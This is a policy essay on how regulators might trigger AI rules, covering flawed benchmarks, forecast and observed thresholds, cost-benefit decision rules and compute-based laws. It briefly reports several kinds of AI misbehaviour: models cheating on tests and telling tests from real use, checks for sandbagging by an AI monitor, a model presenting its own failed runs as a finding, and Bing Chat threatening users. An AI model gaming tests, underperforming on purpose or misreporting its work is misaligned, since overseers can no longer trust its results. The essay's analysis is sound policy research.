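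Benchmarks test finished models, but they can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check models' fixes to real software, was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI said it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, but many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. Solutions that passed were not always useful either. Human maintainers rejected about half of those they reviewed, for reasons such as poor code or breaking a project's conventions. A regulator could not have told from a score of 80% which of these errors was largest.

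Other benchmarks have similar problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, in its latest reviews, verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four more.

Even a sound benchmark soon becomes too easy. Sarma and colleagues found that models often approach the maximum score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in the fall of 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill.

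A test on which models already get the top score can still work as a trigger if the danger begins at a lower score. If a law required safeguards at 60% on ExploitBench, for example, a model that scored 100% would clearly need them. But if the danger begins with attacks harder than any in the test, officials can no longer use it to tell whether models are getting closer to that point. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and charities pay for a steady supply of new tests, run outside the AI companies, with some questions kept secret so that developers cannot train on them. However, a new test has no past results, so lawmakers have little evidence for deciding which score should count as dangerous.

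### Getting a model's best performance

The tools, instructions and computing budget that testers give a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

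According to MindStudio, an AI software company, OpenAI used a similar adapter with the earlier GPT-6 Astra to let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. If products such as ChatGPT normally work this way, the adapted test is arguably closer to real use. But MindStudio criticizes OpenAI for comparing its result with the results of older models tested under less favorable conditions.

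GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The standard setup is better for comparing models, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on it, with 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). A regulator who wants to know what a model can do when someone uses it well should give more weight to GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. A law that applied to models scoring at least 90% would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra under one setup but not the other, and the law might not specify which to use.

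A high score on a valid test shows that a model has a capability, but a low score may show only that the testers did not find the right way to use the model. This makes it much harder to prove that a capability is absent than that it is present, which is one reason Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. Testers also have a few weeks and a limited budget, while users may spend years finding better ways to use the same model. A regulator who relies on a low score is therefore forecasting that nobody will soon do much better with the model than the testers did.

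That forecast is especially risky for open-weight models, which anyone can modify and run without supervision. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. A tester who stopped after spending $100 on each version might have reported that the model could not do it, but a criminal could easily afford the full $1,000.

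Models can distort the results too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to tell tests from real use, so a test before release can miss a dangerous capability. Some models also cheat on tests, and if testers don't notice, the score overstates what the model can do. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI monitor to read the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and caught many cases of cheating. The same review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

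### What a score says about real work

Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks, but Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how it also tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and no model fully met the standard on any task.

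In an earlier round, reported in October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models of the time met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had handed it in. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

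This test can also understate what models do. Hong and colleagues removed a task that involved making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average covers only the tasks they haven't. A regulator who saw the average stay at 65% for a year could conclude that progress had stopped, even though models had mastered one task after another.

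Another test of professional work ranks the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor performance in software engineering. This result is compatible with Epoch AI's, because an organization that publishes research needs different skills from a chip designer or a trader. But a law that referred to "the most capable model" would apply to a different company depending on which test the regulator used.

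Combining tests into an index can hide differences between capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch AI's index into parts. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lower in software engineering, 164 to 167. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. A regulator worried about automated hacking would learn more from the software engineering score than from the overall one.

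Epoch AI's scores for a given model also change. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart's newsletter of October 23 put it at 166. Statistical offices similarly revise economic figures, and a central bank can respond to a revision at its next meeting. With a legal trigger at 165, whether Fable 5.1 was classed as safe or dangerous would have depended on which score was used.

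A more basic problem with such scores, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but going from 160 to 170 on a capability index may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 150 to 160. Researchers therefore cannot use the scores to settle whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

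Lewis's point is a bigger problem for forecast triggers than for observed ones. Extending a trend line requires the units to mean the same thing next year as they did last year, whereas an observed trigger only requires that a higher score means a more capable model. Regulators would still have to decide at which score the danger starts. Instead of using a score, they could name a task, such as breaking into a fully updated browser without help, and check whether a model can do it.

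### When models outgrow the tests

METR's time horizons come closer to a meaningful unit, because people understand what an hour of skilled work is. But Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

Measurement is difficult partly because METR has to time people on the tasks. A 27-hour task takes one person more than half a working week, and a reliable average requires several people. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its tests have far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that the times for the long ones are more often guesses. A model that can do nearly all of the tasks also fails too rarely for METR to find its limit. This is why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra discussed in March had such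 a wide margin of error.

Human failures also complicate the calculation. METR's original method averages the times of people who finish a task and ignores those who try and fail. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the tasks turn out to be harder for people than the original averages suggest. A horizon of 27 hours would become 35 to 40 hours. If a law set its threshold at 30 hours, the model would reach it only if failed attempts were counted.

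AI performance is also hard to measure on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A computer cannot grade such work, so the result depends on experts, who are slow and may disagree. People who choose research directions at AI companies constantly rely on this kind of judgment, so a regulator watching for AI that can run AI research by itself would have to measure it.

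### Who sees a capability first

A developer can test a model months before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Outside evaluators may get access next, on terms the developer negotiates, and then perhaps a government. The public usually has to wait for release.

METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. An official who read only the published report could not judge which interpretation was right.

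Evaluators sometimes have to rely on what a developer tells them, because an outsider can't easily find out how a company trained a model. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything might make the test results misleading, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results. This is reasonable, but it means that the evaluator's independent conclusion depends partly on statements by the company it is evaluating.

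Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It reports the company's own figures on how much AI research its models do, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk teams have. That would make the figures easier to trust, although Anthropic chose which figures to publish and can change its mind about the access unless a law requires it.

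### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a capability that the public could not observe. In the preceding months, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before the models did. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

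US agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier without naming the companies. In its own notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers outside the government could not tell how worried to be.

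A law that waits for "evidence" could have required very different things in this case.

| Standard of evidence | What would have to happen | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attacker uses a weakness to read or forge protected data | The companies reported no attack |
| Capability, seen by the developer | Researchers find a weakness with a model | This happened in "recent months" |
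| Capability, known to the government | The developer tells officials | This happened before December 2 |
| Capability, confirmed in public | Independent cryptographers reproduce the finding | They could not, without the methods |

A regulator who required observed harm would have had no grounds to act, and might have had none for years, because a spy who can read encrypted messages has good reason to hide it. Attackers can also copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later, so much of the harm may already be unavoidable by the time anyone notices it.

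Under a standard of observed capability, the US government could act as soon as it believed the companies, but other governments had to wait to be told. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after the United States had briefed it. A country that neither the companies nor the US government had briefed would have learned of the capability from the public announcements.

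The US government learned of this ability because Anthropic and OpenAI looked for it and chose to report it. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic skills before release partly to give defenders time to prepare. A developer that never ran such tests would have had nothing to report, and one that wanted to use or sell the weaknesses could have kept them secret. The two companies also pointed out that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

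Secrecy also makes exaggerated claims harder to notice. The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, which would have helped attackers. But without seeing the methods, outside cryptographers could not judge how practical an attack would be, or how much of the work had been done by the models rather than the researchers. A regulator considering limits on such models would want to know both.

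Defenders at least had a remedy, thanks to an earlier forecast. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for encryption that should withstand quantum computers, although nobody had built a quantum computer that could break existing encryption. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to this encryption, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

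## Weighing false alarms against late responses

The new encryption standards were based on a forecast. If nothing had ever threatened the old encryption, companies would have paid for an unnecessary switch, but having no replacement ready in December 2026 would have been much worse. A regulator deciding whether to act on an AI forecast must also compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a late response.

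### A decision rule

Suppose a regulator can order safeguards today or wait until tests show that a dangerous capability exists. Let p be the chance that the capability arrives during the forecast period, and F the loss from a false alarm. Let M be the harm the capability would do if nobody ever responded, and d the share of M that occurs before a delayed response takes effect.

A regulator who acts now loses F if the capability does not arrive. A regulator who waits loses d × M if it does. Acting now is better on average when

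(1 − p) × F < p × d × M

which is the same as

p > F / (F + dM)

With F = 1 and M = 9 in the same unit, the regulator should act once p exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, if all the harm comes before a delayed response can work (d = 1). If a fast response would prevent nine tenths of the same harm, d is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%.

A fast response helps only if someone notices the capability. Suppose tests catch it 80% of the time. Waiting then allows a tenth of the harm in four cases out of five and all of it in the fifth, so d is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, and the threshold falls to 28%. At the start of 2025, forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' biological and related risks. With these invented costs, a regulator relying on that forecast would have waited if the tests were perfect, but acted if they caught 80% of dangerous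 capabilities.

The table shows the thresholds for two sizes of harm, with F = 1.

| | All harm comes before a response (d = 1) | Fast response, tests catch 80% (d = 0.28) | Fast response, perfect tests (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9 | 10% | 28% | 53% |
| M = 99 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about what to do if they disagree about how large the harm would be. Nobody has measured M for an AI catastrophe, and someone who picks a large enough number can justify acting on almost any forecast.

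### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule assumes that safeguards against a real danger cost the same whether they start early or late, so that the cost cancels out. But early safeguards also cost something in the months before the danger arrives. If that extra cost equals F, acting now incurs it even when the forecast is right, and the condition becomes p > F/(dM). For M = 9, the threshold rises only from 10% to 11% when a late response would be useless (d = 1). It rises from 28% to 40% when d is 0.28, and exceeds 100% when d is 0.1, so the regulator should then wait even if the capability is certain to arrive.

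The safeguards may also work badly. If they prevent only half of the harm whenever they start, acting early gains half as much, and the threshold rises from 28% to 44%. But the rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. Many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a catastrophe, which is a reason to act at a lower probability.

The rule also lets the regulator decide only once. A real regulator can wait three months, look at new evidence and decide again, which is valuable when one of the choices is permanent.

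### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when people expect to learn more, an irreversible choice such as developing a natural area has to meet a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Because a developed area can't be restored, developing it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the benefit of keeping that chance "option value."

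Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights. If the model is harmless, publication is worth 10 a year to society. If it is dangerous, society loses 20 a year. The chance that it is dangerous is 25%, and a year of testing will show whether it is. Publishing now is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 a year on average, or 5 over two years, which is better than never publishing. Testing for a year and then publishing only if the model is harmless is better still, because the second year alone is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 on average.

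The answer changes if the company keeps the weights and offers the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw a dangerous model after a year. Releasing the model now is worth 2.5 in the first year and 7.5 in the second, or 10 in total, and waiting a year would lose the first 2.5.

Irreversibility is also an argument against bad laws. In the same example, a ban that nobody could repeal would be worth 0, less than publishing the weights immediately. The best policy for open weights is a temporary hold, because it keeps both choices open. Real laws are rarely that permanent, although a useless one can be hard to repeal.

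Knowledge can also be irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a mathematical study relevant to speed limits that adapt as evidence arrives, assumes that people who have learned to build bombs "will always know how to". A regulator who applied this to AI would have to consider what developers learn while training a model, even if they never release the model.

### Brainard's argument for smaller steps

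A central bank can use William Brainard's argument for caution to calculate how large a step to take. In the worked example about interest rates, the bank had to raise rates by four points to lower inflation by two, because each point lowered inflation by half a point. If that half point is an average, with a standard deviation of a quarter point, a larger increase brings inflation closer to target on average, but it also magnifies the effect of any error in the bank's estimate.

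If the bank wants to minimize the average squared miss, as economists usually assume, it should take this fraction of the full step:

1 / (1 + v²)

The standard deviation of the effect divided by its average, v, is 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. The fraction is therefore 0.8, so the bank should raise its rate by 3.2 points instead of the full four. This reduces the average squared miss from 1.0 to 0.8. If the standard deviation were as large as the average effect, the bank should raise its rate by only half the full amount.

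Brainard's result applies to uncertainty about the policy's effect. A bank that knows exactly how its interest rate affects inflation but is unsure how high inflation will be should still respond in full to its best estimate. The economist Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a bank may even need to respond more strongly if it does not know how persistent inflation is, because inflation that proves persistent will be harder to bring down later.

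An AI regulator has good reason to follow Brainard when a measure can be applied in degrees. It could require tests of the few most capable models first and add others if the tests prove useful. The argument fails for measures that work only when they are complete. Protecting half of the copies of a model's weights does little, for example, because a thief needs only one. The argument also assumes that doing too much and doing too little are equally bad, which is reasonable for small misses of an inflation target but not for an engineered epidemic.

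### How fast should society adopt AI?

Since 2023, economists have built formal models of how fast society should adopt or develop AI. They reach different recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether AI is dangerous.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, some industries can't switch back, and the more productive the technology has become, the greater the damage. People learn about this risk simply by watching, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

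The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually to speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming would have fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

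In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because faster growth also makes a disaster worse, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits are far in the future. This result depends heavily on how much people value that future, which they discount at 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

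Years without a disaster can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth launch.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms only by adopting AI, so waiting teaches them nothing. When adoption is reversible, it can then be best to adopt quickly even if AI is more likely than not to disappoint. Suppose the model on the company's own servers now has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Society should expect to lose 2 in the first year (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). But it will then know whether to withdraw the model, so the second year is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10), and releasing the model is worth 4 overall. When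 adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a limited release is sometimes best, because it reveals some of the harms without locking in all of the damage.

Each assumption about learning fits some AI risks. Researchers can study whether a model helps novices with laboratory work before its developer releases it, as Active Site did with models that were already available. But they can't learn much about a model's effect on wages until many people use it. Delaying a release is therefore a better way to learn about weapons risks than about effects on jobs.

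*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds disagreement between developers and the regulator. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first, and developers are more optimistic about its safety than the rest of society. Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it requires a limited test, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. The regulator therefore uses both kinds of trigger, requiring tests based on a forecast of harm and making the final decision based on what the tests show.

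In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, making developers pay for the damage isn't enough, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. The regulator could tax the expected damage in advance, but the right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to lower their bill. In a working paper, Gans finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The two results are compatible, because liability also works well in Guerreiro and colleagues' model when developers and society agree about the risk and developers can afford to pay for the damage.

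Two features of the model favor the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs about risk, so a regulator who is far too pessimistic would still seem to choose well. Their main case also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system after the test. When the first release is permanent, they find that the regulator should just allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. That rule seems too simple for open-weight models, because a developer could test a model on its own servers before publishing the weights.

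Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studied a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The regulator also promises not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't take the lead. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the study, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time.

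Gan sets the risk ceiling at about 5% a month for three companies combined. To keep risk below it, safety research must reduce the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, which takes nearly six halvings. If developers used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

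One policy comes fairly close to this limit. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original path a year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so developing models at the original speed takes an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and they can use the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

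Gan states that these figures are implications of the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rule and that computing power keeps growing whatever the regulator does. The most useful result, which depends less on these numbers, is that a government promising both a low risk and a short delay doesn't know whether it can deliver both, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

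The scenario also shows how little time a regulator might have to respond to an observation. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. In the decision rule, d would be close to 1 for almost any response that takes longer than three months.

### What each mistake costs

The examples counted the harm from a false alarm as 1, but the real harm is hard to know. Sarma and colleagues list several kinds. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than startups can. Rules that discourage open-source development may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and broad restrictions could stop people from using AI for defense. Some researchers will also abandon projects or never start them, and nobody can count the discoveries they would have made.

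Researchers can sometimes find evidence of this last harm. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the prospect of wider product liability arose. Not every patent represents a useful invention, and wider liability might also have discouraged some dangerous products, but the size of the fall shows that companies can react strongly to a rule that may never apply to them.

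In *Cochrane's Law*, Sooran also quotes John Cochrane's argument, from an essay on AI, that Europe essentially banned genetically modified food without scientific evidence of harm, and that similar bans then spread to poorer countries. The bans covered rice with added vitamin A, which Cochrane credits with saving the sight of millions. Farmers have grown very little of this rice, so that figure is at best an estimate of what it could do. The harm from a false alarm is often a forecast too, and people can exaggerate it as easily as a danger.

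Cochrane has better evidence for his point about established companies. He writes that when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones, the predicted harm to consumers did not appear, but it became clear how much the old rules had held back competition. He suspects large technology companies of similarly using fears about AI safety to hold back competition from startups and open-source developers.

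Early rules can also use the wrong criteria to decide which models they cover. Leicht points out in *A Moving Target* that even the late additions to the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models soon needed adjustment, because they relied on training computation and developers had found other ways to improve their models. Leicht thinks California's vetoed SB 1047 would have had similar trouble classifying the most advanced models. A badly defined rule can be costly even if the danger is real, because companies pay to comply while the dangerous models fall outside it.

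If regulation comes late, developers may release dangerous models without safeguards, and governments may then improvise rules in a crisis. Sarma and colleagues observe that such harms are vivid and everyone can see who failed to prepare, whereas the harm from acting too early is spread out and delayed. They warn that the usual argument for preparing, that a late response does more harm than a false alarm, can justify almost any amount of spending if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. They recommend measures that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to evaluate AI systems.

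### Cheap and expensive measures

F differs so much between measures that it makes little sense to ask for a single level of confidence before "regulating AI". The next table, which again uses invented costs, shows the case in which M is 9 and tests catch 80% of dangerous capabilities.

| Measure | Cost | Effect | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests | 0.05 | Raises detection from 80% to 95% | 4% |
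| Safeguards on the most capable models | 1 | Prevents the harm that a delayed response would miss | 28% |
| A pause in development | 10 | The same | 80% |

Better tests lower d from 0.28 to 0.145 (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1). If the regulator intends to wait and the capability arrives, the tests prevent harm worth 9 × 0.135, or about 1.2. They cost 0.05 whether or not it arrives, so they are worth buying if p is above 0.05 ÷ 1.2, or about 4%. If p is 10%, a regulator should wait before ordering safeguards but start testing immediately. Once the better tests are in place, waiting is safer, so the threshold for safeguards rises from 28% to 43%. This gives people who dislike early restrictions a good reason to support early testing.

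The pause costs ten times as much as the safeguards and has the same effect, so it makes sense here only if cheaper safeguards would fail. They would fail in Gan's scenario, because developers need time to invent the protection.

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

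Casper and colleagues argue that if governments demand evidence before they pass any rule, the evidence may never appear. Companies have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may even avoid writing the evidence down, and the paper quotes legal advice that warns them against recording dangers in documents an opposing lawyer could use in court. A government that waits for such companies to reveal a problem learns little by waiting, so it gets little of the option value that would justify the delay.

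Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Critics can reply that disclosure is also burdensome and that small duties tend to grow. Casper and colleagues answer that these duties are much lighter than substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most burdensome of the 15 measures. They also say that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

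The first answer is convincing for registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. It is weaker for independent risk assessments, which require outside experts and access to confidential systems, and it doesn't help a smaller company that has made no such promises. The second answer depends on legislators adding duties only when the evidence supports them. Cochrane's examples suggest that they also add duties because established companies want protection. Still, a reporting duty would have to grow a great deal before it burdened companies as much as a pause, and legislators who fear this can object to later duties when someone proposes them.

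### Different triggers for different policies

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different areas of policy. Measures against security and safety risks should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue regardless of forecasts, since these investments take years to pay off and stopping and restarting them is expensive. Policies on jobs and education can respond to observed effects such as layoffs and falling wages.

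The decision rule gives roughly the same answers, because d is usually small for job losses and close to 1 for an engineered epidemic.

Sarma and colleagues make an exception for jobs. If AI automated many kinds of office work at once, the losses could come too suddenly for retraining and ordinary unemployment insurance to cope. They therefore want governments to prepare support before the losses occur, since the legislation and administration can take years, but to start paying it only after observing them. On security, they similarly recommend that strict measures follow a demonstrated capability, but that governments build their ability to test models early enough to be ready if dangerous capabilities arrive at the early end of the plausible range.

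### Preparing capacities instead of predicting

If preparation matters more than the exact date, a government could try to prepare without predicting what will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, adapted from defense planning and decision-making under deep uncertainty. Planners write varied crisis scenarios, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each one, and prioritize the capacities that would help in many scenarios or that nothing else could replace.

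The United Kingdom's preparation for pandemics is an example of what can go wrong. The government knew that a pandemic was a serious danger, since influenza was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a disease that spread widely through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. The UK's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. This could exclude an AI danger just because nobody can estimate its probability well.

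Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyber threats. They identified 65 capacities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Two of them, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capacities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and the ability to contain an AI system already in use came first with 32%. In most cases, a government could not have used the capacity in time unless it had prepared in advance.

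The ratings came mainly from the research team itself, which says it is not strongly committed to the results. Still, the ratings suggest that a government could agree on some preparations without first agreeing on how likely each danger is. A government that knows who can order a company to shut down a model, and has practiced doing it, lowers d in the decision rule for many dangers at once.

Forecasts still affect such plans through the choice of scenarios. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capacities was biased toward that threat. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues wrote scenarios for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis intentionally. But they had already chosen four kinds of crisis because other researchers considered them especially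 worrying. A government that can't afford all 65 capacities would also have to decide which scenarios to leave uncovered, and to do that it would probably have to judge which are least likely.

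## What current laws and company policies act on

Legislatures have mostly tied their rules to the amount of computation used to train a model, while AI companies have mostly tied theirs to capabilities. Few of them described this as a choice between forecasts and observations. The companies differ over how sure they need to be that a model has a capability before their rules apply.

### Laws that count computation

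The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) meets this standard. The developer must test the model, partly by attacking it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

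Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. They plan large training runs and reserve the chips well ahead, so they usually know before training ends whether they will cross it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before anyone can test it.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model poses no systemic risk. For example, the model might have taken a great deal of computation to train but turned out far weaker than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The developer therefore has to show that the danger is absent, much as Anthropic had to with Claude Opus 4. The Commission can also give this status to a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of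 business users.

American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who have started training one and intend to use that much. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The Illinois law is similar but will also require every large developer to undergo annual independent audits, whatever its models can do.

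The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this was more computation than anyone had yet used to train a model, while the EU's threshold was roughly what the most powerful models of the time had used. The American threshold was therefore purely a forecast, because no model above it existed to test.

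### Why computation is a weakening guide

Anderljung and Korinek supported these thresholds as a first step, but they called computation only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Computation has since become a weaker proxy for capability.

More efficient training is one reason that a capable model can fall below a computation threshold. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a rate that Anthropic's safety policy uses as an illustration, a developer could match a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in two years. That is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

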